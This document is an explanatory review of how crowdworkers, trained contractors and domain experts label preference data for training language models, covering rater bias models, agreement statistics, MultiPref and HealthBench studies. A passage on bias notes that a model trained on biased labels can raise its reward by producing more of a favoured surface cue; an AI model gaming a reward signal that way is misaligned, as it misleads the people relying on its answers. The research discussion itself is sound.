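# Expert and Crowdworker Preference Labels: Which Errors Change and Which Persist

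## Preference labels, the people who make them, and two kinds of error

A preference label records which of two or more answers a person judged better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect these labels by the tens of thousands to train models toward answers that people like and to rank finished models. The people who make the labels are called raters. Some are crowdworkers, who take short paid tasks on an online platform and need no training in the subject. Others are trained contractors, who have passed tests and work under long instructions with regular feedback. A smaller number are domain experts, who have a professional or advanced academic qualification in the subject of the answer.

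Companies that build models pay for expert labelers even though they cost more than crowdworkers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still hiring human specialists for this work, although they had the strongest models. The benefit of hiring experts depends on which mistakes their qualifications prevent, and identifying those mistakes requires looking at how a label is produced.

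### From one choice to a reward model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the most effective ways to deal with stress. One answer recommends regular exercise, a healthy diet, enough sleep, time to relax and a support system of friends, family or a professional. Another recommends tennis, yoga or running a marathon, ten hours of sleep, no caffeine, and meditation with "a professional like John Zen". The pair comes from *Style Over Substance* by Wu and Aji (2023), who had GPT-4 write the second answer with small errors, mostly invented names and wrong numbers. A rater in a hurry sees two fluent paragraphs of about the same length, and the second is more specific. The rater picks one or declares a tie, and the dataset records the question, both answers and the result.

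Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many preference labels into a training signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure OpenAI used on GPT-3. Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

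For each pair, the reward model's training minimises

loss = −log logistic(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where r is the score of an answer and logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13. The gap between two scores is therefore an estimate of the log odds that a rater will prefer one answer, and a gap of two points stands for a probability of 88%. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If most raters choose the paragraph with John Zen in it, the reward model fits the data best by scoring that paragraph higher.

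### Three groups of raters

Crowdworkers mostly come from open marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and researchers screen them by track record. Wu and Aji accepted only workers in the United States with more than 5,000 completed assignments and a success rate of at least 99%. They limited each worker to 20 pairs and blocked the submit button for the first 20 seconds. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, screened more lightly. They looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of their data at Anthropic and kept those who wrote varied, sophisticated conversations, conjecturing that good writers would also be good judges. They told workers that lying is not helpful, but they did not expect much fact-checking. Mechanical Turk typically pays per task. Anthropic also found raters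 on Upwork, a freelance site where it could easily pay by the hour. It found high-quality work easier to encourage there, though the per-task workers produced data much faster.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelling work. To qualify, candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average mark of six out of seven for the writing. Those who passed got an onboarding course, detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. Feedback of this sort can change labels a good deal. In quality checks for the safety dataset *BeaverTails* (2023), agreement between 70 full-time raters and the research team rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports an estimated average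 wage of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, roughly two to two and a half times the local average. Both papers call these people crowdworkers, but they worked full days and had a standing relationship with the research team, so they were effectively trained contractors.

Domain experts need a credential to take part. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for judging science and mathematics answers, and work experience in software engineering for judging code. Three to five people judged each pair and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could check claims with a search engine but could not use AI chatbots. They also had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset is of little use for some of the subjects where expertise would matter most.

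Expert pay is harder to determine. Wang and colleagues report that Scale AI sets it by project, skill and local cost of living, but they publish no rates. Wu and Aji report only that experts cost more, which is why they gave their experts 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Each expert judged ten pairs in about 20 minutes, or about two minutes per pair. That is six times the minimum delay the study imposed on crowdworkers, whose actual average may have been longer.

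Experts tend to differ from crowdworkers in knowledge, time, tools and pay all at once. When a study finds that experts catch more mistakes, some of the gain may come from having more time or a search engine rather than from greater knowledge.

### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers very different people. In Wu and Aji, it means someone educated and fluent in English. The 20 experts each held at least a master's degree, in any subject, from an English-speaking country. The questions required no special knowledge, because the study deliberately excluded mathematics, coding and numerical estimation.

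MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues described in 2024, uses a stricter definition of an expert, which *ResponseRank* (2025) explains is someone with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of its 10,461 pairs, so MultiPref is one of the few datasets that allow two rater pools, the groups from which raters are drawn, to be compared on the same answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) makes that comparison and adds a second from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, between the benchmark's own authors and outside experts. The benchmark's authors have the advantage of knowing what each question is meant to test, but that has little to do with knowing the subject.

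Medicine has the most formal credentials, but the title "physician" still covers different levels of training. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compares two groups of physicians. In one, 80 of the 90 members were residents, doctors still in specialist training. The other had 45 members, all attending physicians or more senior. The physicians applied a rubric, a list of up to 30 criteria per answer, and decided whether the answer met each one. This differs from preference labeling because the criteria specify what to check.

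A finding that "experts do no better" may therefore mean only that a master's degree does not help people judge answers to everyday questions. That would not be evidence about how well cardiologists judge answers about cardiology.

### A model of the choice

The logistic formula inside the reward model is also a theory of the rater. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model: each answer has a hidden score, and the chance that one beats the other depends on the difference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, extend it by letting the hidden score shift with the rater's condition, for instance under prolonged stress. A similar extension separates what a rater ought to respond to from everything else:

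P(rater prefers A) = logistic(a·Δquality + Σ b_k·Δcue_k + c·order)

Here Δquality is how much better answer A really is than answer B. Each Δcue_k is the difference between them on a surface cue, a visible feature such as length, confidence or polish that a rater can use instead of checking the content. The order term is +1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. The weight a is the rater's sensitivity to real quality, b_k is the weight on cue k, and c is the weight on position. An ideal rater has a large a, and every b_k and c are zero. Studies often report bias as odds ratios, which can be calculated from b_k. One more unit of cue k multiplies the odds of choosing an answer by e^(b_k), so a weight of 0.8 multiplies them by 2.2.

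Of the two answers on stress, we call the sound one A and assume it is one unit better in quality, while the John Zen answer is one unit ahead in specific detail. The example below uses invented weights and averages out position to show what expertise can do.

| What happens to the weights | Example | Chance of choosing the sound answer | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker, for comparison | a = 0.5, b = 0.8 | 43% | |
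| a rises | a = 1.5, b = 0.8 | 67% | It shrinks |
| b_k falls to zero | a = 0.5, b = 0 | 62% | Expertise removes it |
| b_k stays, and so does a | a = 0.5, b = 0.8 | 43% | It persists in full |
| b_k falls to zero, a new b_k appears | a = 0.5, b = 0, new b = 0.8 | 43% | Another error replaces it |

The new cue in the last row might be technical vocabulary, if the unsound answer contains more of it. Such vocabulary means nothing to a layperson but sounds like competence to a specialist. The expert in that row errs exactly as often as the crowdworker, but for a different reason.

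In this frame, expertise changes an error if the weights behind it differ between two pools of raters who judge the same pairs. An error persists if its b_k is the same in both pools, even if the number of wrong labels falls. In the second row, for example, the expert chooses the better answer more often because a is higher, but specific detail sways the choice as much as before. When neither rater can see a flaw, the quality term drops out and each picks the more specific answer 69% of the time.

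Position bias can also differ between experts and crowdworkers. In Wu and Aji, the crowdworkers leaned toward the first answer and the experts toward the second. The paper is inconsistent about the crowdworkers, calling them almost unbiased in its introduction but reporting a notable preference for the first answer in its analysis. The expert figure is based on 200 comparisons.

Raters who would choose more consistently if asked again have larger values of every weight, including biases, so comparing the ratio b_k/a is often safer than comparing the weights themselves. The ratio gives the amount of real quality that one unit of a cue can outweigh, which is 1.6 units for the crowdworker in the table and 0.5 for the expert with the higher a. The formula also doesn't allow for ties, which make up about 26% of the judgments in the version of MultiPref that *ResponseRank* uses. A rater's a also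 depends on working conditions, falling when the rater has 20 seconds and rising when they may use a search engine.

### Noise, bias and taste

A rater who understands both answers but clicks the wrong button makes a random error. The content of the answers doesn't predict which way such errors will go, so they tend to cancel over many raters. A systematic error, or bias, has a direction that some feature of the answer or the task does predict. For example, Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. The address is a surface cue with a positive b_k, so adding more raters who never open the link will mostly add votes for the same answer.

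Raters can disagree without either being wrong. If two people ask about stress, one may want three lines and the other a plan for the week, so they can prefer different answers even with full knowledge of both. In the model, such differences in taste change what Δquality means for a given rater but don't affect b_k or c. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counts the pairs on which raters favoured opposite answers, excluding those where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this count, raters disagreed on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. These percentages are not error rates, because the count doesn't separate disagreements over taste from disagreements over facts.

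Preference labels can also depend on how the instructions are worded. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. They treat this as a flaw in the questionnaire that better wording could fix, and distinguish it from real differences in values. In early work at OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A pleasant answer with a false detail could win under the first instruction and lose under the second without anyone misjudging it.

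Inconsistent raters do not necessarily answer at random. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Pure noise around a shared opinion would mostly have cancelled out, so the inconsistent raters must have leaned one way. People may hold no settled view on harm, however, and the problem could well be smaller for factual comparisons.

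### Agreement is not accuracy

Since the right answer is often unknown, studies usually report how far raters agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who guess will agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance, given how often each rater picks each option. Say two raters judge 100 pairs. Both choose A on 45 and both choose B on 25, so p_o is 0.70. Each of them chose A 60 times, so chance alone would give 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

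Published agreement values are hard to compare. Wu and Aji report a kappa of 0.08 between crowdworkers and experts with ties included, which is close to chance. Wang and colleagues report 0.89, but they used a weighted kappa, which penalises opposite verdicts far more than small differences in strength. They also kept only the three judgments per pair that agreed best, and discarded pairs where even those three differed widely. This filtering accounts for part of the 0.89. In that dataset, specialists agreed with one another no better than generalists did, with values of 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, against 0.896 for general questions.

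Even a correctly computed kappa measures only whether raters choose alike, and they can do so for a bad reason. Suppose the more polished answer in each pair is always the wrong one and appears first half the time. Two raters who judge only by polish, with a weight of 3 on polish and no sensitivity to quality, agree on 91% of the pairs, for a kappa of 0.82, but are right on only 5%. Two raters who ignore polish and are modestly sensitive to quality (a = 1, with the answers one unit apart) agree on 61%, for a kappa of 0.21, but are right on 73%, so hiring by agreement would select the less accurate raters.

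Published agreement rates also warrant caution. Ouyang and colleagues' screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired through the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The lower rate probably doesn't mean that the test produced worse raters. The rise to about 90% in *BeaverTails* shows that raters learned to apply the research team's standard, which is useful to the team whether or not the standard is sound. Measuring accuracy requires evidence independent of the raters, such as a program that fails its tests, a source that contradicts the claim, or a flaw that the researchers planted, as Wu and Aji did.

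For a model trained on preference labels, whether the errors are noise or bias matters more than how many there are. Random errors make the learned reward less precise, but their effect fades as labels accumulate. A bias favors the same cue in label after label, so the reward model learns that cue as part of what people want, and the language model can then raise its score by producing more of it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis about biases that come from the rater's own condition, and they have not yet collected data to test it. The same reasoning holds for any cue whose weight stays above zero across the rater pool.

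## How often crowdworkers and experts disagree, and experts with one another

The most direct figures on how often crowdworkers and experts disagree come from a single-author preprint by Jha, dated August 2026. Jha examined four datasets but could use only two, MultiPref and MT-Bench, to compare rater pools. PRISM, for instance, was unsuitable because it assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rated the same answers. There is more evidence on how often experts disagree with one another. That evidence is needed to interpret Jha's figures, because a gap between two pools means little if people within each pool disagree just as often.

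### Crowdworkers and experts on the same pairs

In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts rated each pair of answers on a five-point preference scale. Jha focuses on the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers' label differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these pairs, usually because one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. On 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs, about 265, the two groups picked opposite winners (a winner reversal).

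MT-Bench was labeled by its authors and by outside experts, not by crowdworkers. Jha found 246 comparisons on which each pool was unanimous. The two pools' labels differed on 30.5% of them, and the pools chose opposite winners on 8.5%. That is only 21 reversals, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 12%. MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts reversed each other about as often. The two datasets contain different questions and models, so the match may be a coincidence, but two pools can reverse each other this often without either being uninformed.

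Restricting the analysis to unanimous pools leaves out almost three quarters of MultiPref. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of all pairs. Where the experts agreed, the crowdworkers split about 45% of the time. A pool of two that splits has no majority, so the analyst needs a rule to label it. Suppose both crowdworkers pick B, while one expert picks A and the other picks B. Jha's original rule labels a split pool A if anyone in it chose A. This pair counts as a winner reversal, although three of the four people chose B. If a split counts as a tie instead, the pair is a milder disagreement.

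| Rule for a split pool in MultiPref | Labels differ | Winner reversed | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (unanimous pairs only) | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| A split counts as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The choice of rule matters so much partly because the labels favour B over A by 1.78 to 1. A rule that counts split pools as choosing A will often make them disagree with a pool that unanimously chose B. When splits count as ties, only two unanimous pools can reverse each other, so the 2.5% in the table is the same 265 or so reversed pairs divided by all 10,461. It therefore doesn't show that reversals are rarer than the unanimous pairs suggest. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum, on the grounds that unanimous pairs are easier.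 That is plausible, but confirming it would take more raters per pair.

A bigger gap is that the analysis has no baseline for how often two pools would disagree if they didn't differ. Suppose every rater, crowdworker or expert, has an 82% chance of picking the more popular answer, and nobody calls a tie. Two unanimous pairs of raters would then name opposite winners about 9% of the time by chance, so the 9.2% is compatible with no difference between the pools. A proper baseline would compare two pairs of raters from the same pool, but MultiPref has only one pair from each.

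Jha's test of AI judges gives better evidence that crowdworkers and experts really differ. Three openly available language models each judged 2,500 MultiPref pairs in both orders. If the two pools were interchangeable, the models should have agreed with both equally often. On pairs where a model's choice did not depend on the order, all three models agreed more with the crowdworkers, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Across all pairs the gap was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the three models it was too small to rule out chance. Jha first suggested that the experts' majority labels were noisier, but withdrew this explanation because label noise should produce the largest gap for the most consistent judge, and that model had the smallest.

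Even a real difference would not show which pool was right, because Jha had no independent record of which answer was better. The experts may have caught a false claim that the crowdworkers missed in some reversals, while in others the crowdworkers may have had good reason to prefer a plain answer to a technical one. So 9.2% is the share of unanimous pairs on which hiring one pool instead of the other would have reversed the label, not an error rate for crowdworkers.

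### Why the ranking of models did not move

Jha got the same ranking of the six models in MultiPref from the crowdworkers' labels as from the experts'. The ranking of the six models in MT-Bench also stayed the same. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 1.00 on both datasets.

A ranking can stay the same despite many reversals because it depends on averages. Each reversal moves a win from one model to another, and over thousands of pairs most of these gains and losses cancel. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between their changes exceeds the gap between their win rates. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so models more than about 4.3 points apart have less than a 5% chance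 of swapping.

Adding models to a leaderboard narrows the gaps and creates more neighbouring pairs that could swap. If each pair swaps with probability p, the chance that at least one of K models moves is

P(some model moves) = 1 − (1 − p)^(K−1)

Jha spreads the models evenly over the range of win rates seen in MultiPref. With six models, the gaps between neighbours are 4.0 points, p (the chance that a neighbouring pair swaps places) is about 6%, and the chance that the ranking changes is 28%. With ten models, the gaps shrink to 2.2 points and p rises to about 20%. There are also nine neighbouring pairs instead of five, so the chance that the ranking changes rises to 86%. With 20 models, it is above 99.9%.

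These numbers have less support than they seem to. Jha resampled the real MultiPref comparisons, found that the ranking changed in 28% of the resamples, and took the match with the formula's 28% as a reason to trust the extrapolation. The formula's figure assumes evenly spaced models, but the six real models are unevenly spaced. The closest two are 0.8 points apart and have a 38% chance of swapping by Jha's estimate, so on the same assumptions the whole ranking has at least a 38% chance of changing. With the actual gaps, the formula gives about 60%. The two 28% figures measure different things and probably match by accident. A ranking of ten models would still probably change, because uneven spacing makes swaps more likely, but the estimate rests on shifts in only six models.

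Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier found similar stability between two groups of contractors. They asked a second group, which had not been screened and had produced none of the training data, to compare their trained model with GPT-3. This group preferred the trained model about as often as the original contractors did. When one model is much better liked than another, changing the raters is unlikely to change which one ranks higher.

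A stable ranking is little evidence that individual labels agree, however. Jha argues that disagreement on individual pairs can affect reward models because they train on those labels directly, but Jha tested only the AI judges. An AI judge's rate of agreement with humans also depends on which humans supplied the labels.

### Why two physicians disagree

The most detailed study of disagreement among experts comes from medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The physicians marked whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The judgments covered 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion, nearly all judged exactly twice. As in *ClinConsensus*, the physicians applied set criteria, which should make agreement easier than in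 an open comparison.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so 22.5% disagreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation in the marks came from. They fitted a model of the form

mark = average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

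Differences in how lenient physicians were in general explained 2.4% of the variance, and differences in how easy the criteria were to meet explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average marked criteria as met only about 7 percentage points more often, so replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points.

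The 81.8% of variance includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement between physicians. For example, one answer may tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance while another doesn't, and every physician may agree about both. Based on a rough correction using the disagreement rate, about three fifths of the total variance comes from physicians judging the same case differently, and a little over a fifth comes from real differences between answers.

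Physicians may disagree on a case because one of them has a stable view that colleagues don't share, for instance because of a past patient with the same complaint. They may also disagree because a physician's judgment varies from day to day. HealthBench's data can't be used to separate these causes, since no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies again after some time. On borderline cases, they repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

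Physicians mostly agree on answers that are clearly good or clearly bad, and split on those in between. Part of this pattern is built into the measure, because a case can only have a mixed record if physicians disagreed about it. After Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for this as far as they could, answer quality explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

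HealthBench's physicians disagreed more often when a question was ambiguous or lacked context than when only the medicine was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas compared these cases using tags that the physicians had separately given to some of the questions. One tag marks uncertainty that more information could resolve, such as missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and another marks unsettled medical knowledge. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with resolvable uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% of cases with no tagged uncertainty.

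The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high in cases with resolvable uncertainty as in cases with no uncertainty, but about the same in cases with purely medical uncertainty (odds ratio 1.01). Physicians may recognise an open medical question and agree that the answer should acknowledge it, but fill in a missing detail differently. If a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age, one physician may picture a newborn and another a ten-year-old, and they will then want different advice.

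The odds ratio of 2.55 covers missing context and ambiguous phrasing together. A separate tag for insufficient context alone had an odds ratio of 1.56. The comparison also doesn't appear to adjust for which criterion the physicians were applying, which could matter because they disagreed on 30.0% of cases about whether an answer sought enough context and 19.2% of cases about hedging. The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better-specified questions would leave most of the disagreement in place.

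The study also found no sign that physicians agreed more when they judged answers in their own specialty, but this result is weak. HealthBench doesn't reveal the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred them from the cases each physician received, using a language model to sort the cases by field. A physician's most common field made up only 42% of their cases on average. The inferred specialties are therefore uncertain, and the test could easily miss a real effect, as they acknowledge. A better label can also increase disagreement, as when a cardiologist catches an error that a family doctor overlooks.

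### How the question changes agreement

In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians independently marked whether a model's answers met the adapted criteria. Before a review settled their differences, they agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. The raw rate is close to the 77.5% in the original HealthBench, but the kappa is higher because the Japanese physicians marked criteria as met and unmet about equally often, which makes chance agreement less likely.

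The same project shows that a raw agreement rate can mislead. The physicians also reviewed the wording of the criteria, and agreed 93.7% of the time on whether a criterion needed revision. But nearly all of that agreement came from the 93.6% of criteria that both approved. The published figures imply that they gave the same verdict on only about one of the 65 criteria that at least one of them objected to.

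Agreement improves when the question has a short, known answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) used flashcards from a German medical exam collection, each with a single blank to fill. Ten physicians judged five models' answers to the same 200 questions while seeing the reference answers. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.61. They still disagreed on some answers because they had to decide whether a differently worded or incomplete answer was good enough. They agreed far less on how hard the questions were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

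Outside medicine, the broadest figures come from OpenAI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected work tasks from 44 occupations, including legal, financial and engineering work. For 220 of the tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average. The graders' agreement with one another was 70.8%, using the formula

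agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H is 1 if a grader prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie. A tie against a clear preference therefore earns half credit. Two graders who picked among the three options at random would score 56%, so 70.8% is well short of perfect. Because of the half credit, the figure is not comparable with a plain percentage or a kappa.

GDPval's expert graders did not reach a consensus despite having more time and relevant experience, probably because a report or slide deck can be good in many ways. Patwardhan and colleagues note that graders often considered structure, style and formatting as well as correctness. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. So as models improve, experts may find it harder to agree on which piece of work is better.

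Some of this disagreement may be legitimate. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* that experts' scores can differ because of diverse professional judgment rather than carelessness. They studied nine experts in IT and language technology who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. Their evidence is indirect, since they measured how well a language model could imitate each expert rather than how far the experts agreed. Without examples to learn from, the model matched one expert's exact scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. Adding the expert's own written criteria made one method of imitation worse for seven of the nine. The experts wrote those criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have described their reasoning inaccurately. Disagreement over literary quality may also reflect legitimate differences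 in taste.

### Trained contractors and the researchers who train them

Trained contractors fall between crowdworkers and experts in knowledge, but their agreement rates are not clearly lower than those of professionals. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, used contractors who usually had at least an undergraduate degree. They spent about ten minutes on each comparison and agreed with one another 73% of the time. OpenAI gave half credit when one person was neutral and another was not, as it later did in GDPval, so the 73% is on the same scale as the 70.8% for GDPval's professionals. But judging a researched answer is probably easier than judging a spreadsheet or a legal memo, so the similar rates don't mean that the contractors could have done the professionals' job.

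Agreement between contractors and the researchers who hired them was just as high. In *WebGPT*, the two groups agreed on 74% of around 100 comparisons. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar result for contractors choosing between short summaries of Reddit posts. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

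That agreement came from deliberate training. An earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), found that on Reddit summaries its raters agreed with one another 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38%. These rates can't be compared with the later ones, because the projects presented the choices differently, but they suggest that the 2019 raters shared a standard that differed from the researchers'. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving contractors detailed instructions, answering their questions in a chat room, sending regular feedback and tracking agreement throughout.

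This process makes contractors good substitutes for the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues say they defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired contractors because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. That is reasonable for summaries of everyday posts, since the researchers could read the whole post and check the summary against it. In a subject the researchers don't know, the same training would teach contractors to agree with people who may be wrong.

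The 72.6% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' screened contractors is close to the rate in *WebGPT*, although the two projects may have counted ties differently. Across these OpenAI projects, people with very different qualifications agree on roughly three comparisons in four. How close the two answers are and how subjective the question is seem to affect the rate at least as much as who makes the comparison.

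### When a crowd matches an expert

On some tasks, the majority label from a few crowdworkers usually matches an expert's. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) hired German speakers on the online platform Prolific to identify hostility toward immigrants in TikTok comments. Six workers passed the qualification round, and three to six of them labelled each comment used for evaluation. A domain expert then labelled 120 of those comments without seeing the crowd's labels, and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73).

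The expert and the workers disagreed mostly on comments that the workers also disagreed on. When the workers were unanimous, the expert agreed with them on all but three comments (96.3% agreement). When they were split, agreement fell to 71.8%. The expert also agreed more with individual workers than the workers did with one another, with an average kappa of 0.65 versus 0.47. This suggests that the expert and the workers applied much the same standard, and that much of the workers' disagreement was random error in applying it, which majority voting can reduce.

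Individual workers differed widely, however, with the strictest labelling 37% of comments as hostile and the most lenient 17.5%. The strictest worker differed from the others most on comments about welfare and economic competition, and much less on comments where the hostility was clear or absent. Labels from a single worker would therefore have reflected that person's view of what counts as hostile on contested political topics.

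The task suited a crowd because the comments were short and workers could judge them almost entirely from the text, without checking a source, following a calculation or knowing a specialist field. Hakimi and colleagues also split the judgment into two yes-or-no questions. Workers first decided whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. In an earlier pilot, ten other workers had answered a single question about whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.175. The new questions made workers separate criticism of a policy from hostility to a group, but they can't be credited with all of the improvement because the workers and comments also differed between rounds.

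The comparison with preference labels has limits. It involves one expert and 120 comments, and that expert's reading of hostility is no more a ground truth than the experts' choices in MultiPref. The workers also classified one text at a time instead of choosing between two long answers that might each be better in some respects. The expertise the task required was mostly fluent German and some familiarity with German politics, which the crowdworkers already had.

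## Factual errors: what experts catch and what they still miss

The crowdworkers who matched an expert on hostile comments already knew what the task required. A claim about a drug dose or a chemical reaction is harder to judge, because a rater can read it attentively and still not know whether it is true. An answer loses a comparison over a false claim only if the rater suspects the claim, knows or finds the truth, has time to check, and lets the result decide the label. Expertise mostly helps raters suspect a claim and know the truth. It does less to give them time or to make accuracy outweigh everything else they like about an answer.

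### From a false claim to a label

Many false claims sound plausible to a layperson. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an evaluation of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, gives the example of advice to check a patient's blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The advice sounds careful, and only someone who knows the drug would question it. Of the overviews evaluated, 93.4% passed a general check for incorrect information. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had named in advance specific inaccurate or harmful claims that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one. People who know where an answer is likely to go wrong can find errors that a general check misses.

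Omissions are even harder to catch, because a rater has to know what a complete answer would contain to notice that something is missing. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost against the physicians' criteria, and stated errors accounted for the other 11%.

An expert who suspects a claim is wrong may remember the correct answer, while other raters have to search for it and judge the sources they find. Remembering saves time, but expertise doesn't help when a claim takes ten minutes to check and the rater has only two. A rater who finds an error must still decide how much it matters. Someone may knowingly prefer a clear, thorough answer with a wrong date to a thin one without the error, especially if the instructions put helpfulness first.

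If each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance that an error decides the label is a product:

P(error decides) = P(suspects) × P(knows or finds the truth) × P(has time) × P(lets it decide)

If a crowdworker's four probabilities were 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 (invented values), the error would determine 6% of labels. An expert with the same working conditions might have 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, which gives 25%. Doubling the expert's chance of having enough time, from 0.5 to 1, raises this to 50%. If raters otherwise chose at random, they would prefer the sound answer 53%, 63% and 75% of the time in these three cases. Because the probabilities multiply, a developer who pays for expert knowledge and then rushes the experts loses much of the benefit.

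### Errors that researchers planted

Wu and Aji's early experiment with planted errors, from 2023, used 40 everyday questions. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each question, one for each combination of six kinds and two lengths (about 100 words and about 50). One kind was correct. Three contained factual errors (one minor, several minor or several major). The other two imitated learners of English, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those in which GPT-4 had left out the intended flaw.

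On Mechanical Turk, 377 workers judged all 5,280 comparisons, which covered every pair of answers to each question in both orders. The 20 experts judged a sample of 200.

Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which every kind of answer starts at 1,000 points and gains or loses points with each comparison. The gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

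This is the Bradley–Terry curve, rescaled so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds. A tie counts as half a win. The table applies the formula to the gap between the correct long answer and each flawed long answer, and to the gap between it and the correct answer at half the length.

| Flaw in the other answer | Crowdworkers: gap | Crowdworkers: win rate of the correct long answer | Experts: gap | Experts: win rate of the correct long answer |
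|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 52% | 25 | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 58% | 138 | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 59% | 270 | 83% |
| Half the length, no errors | 121 | 67% | 133 | 68% |
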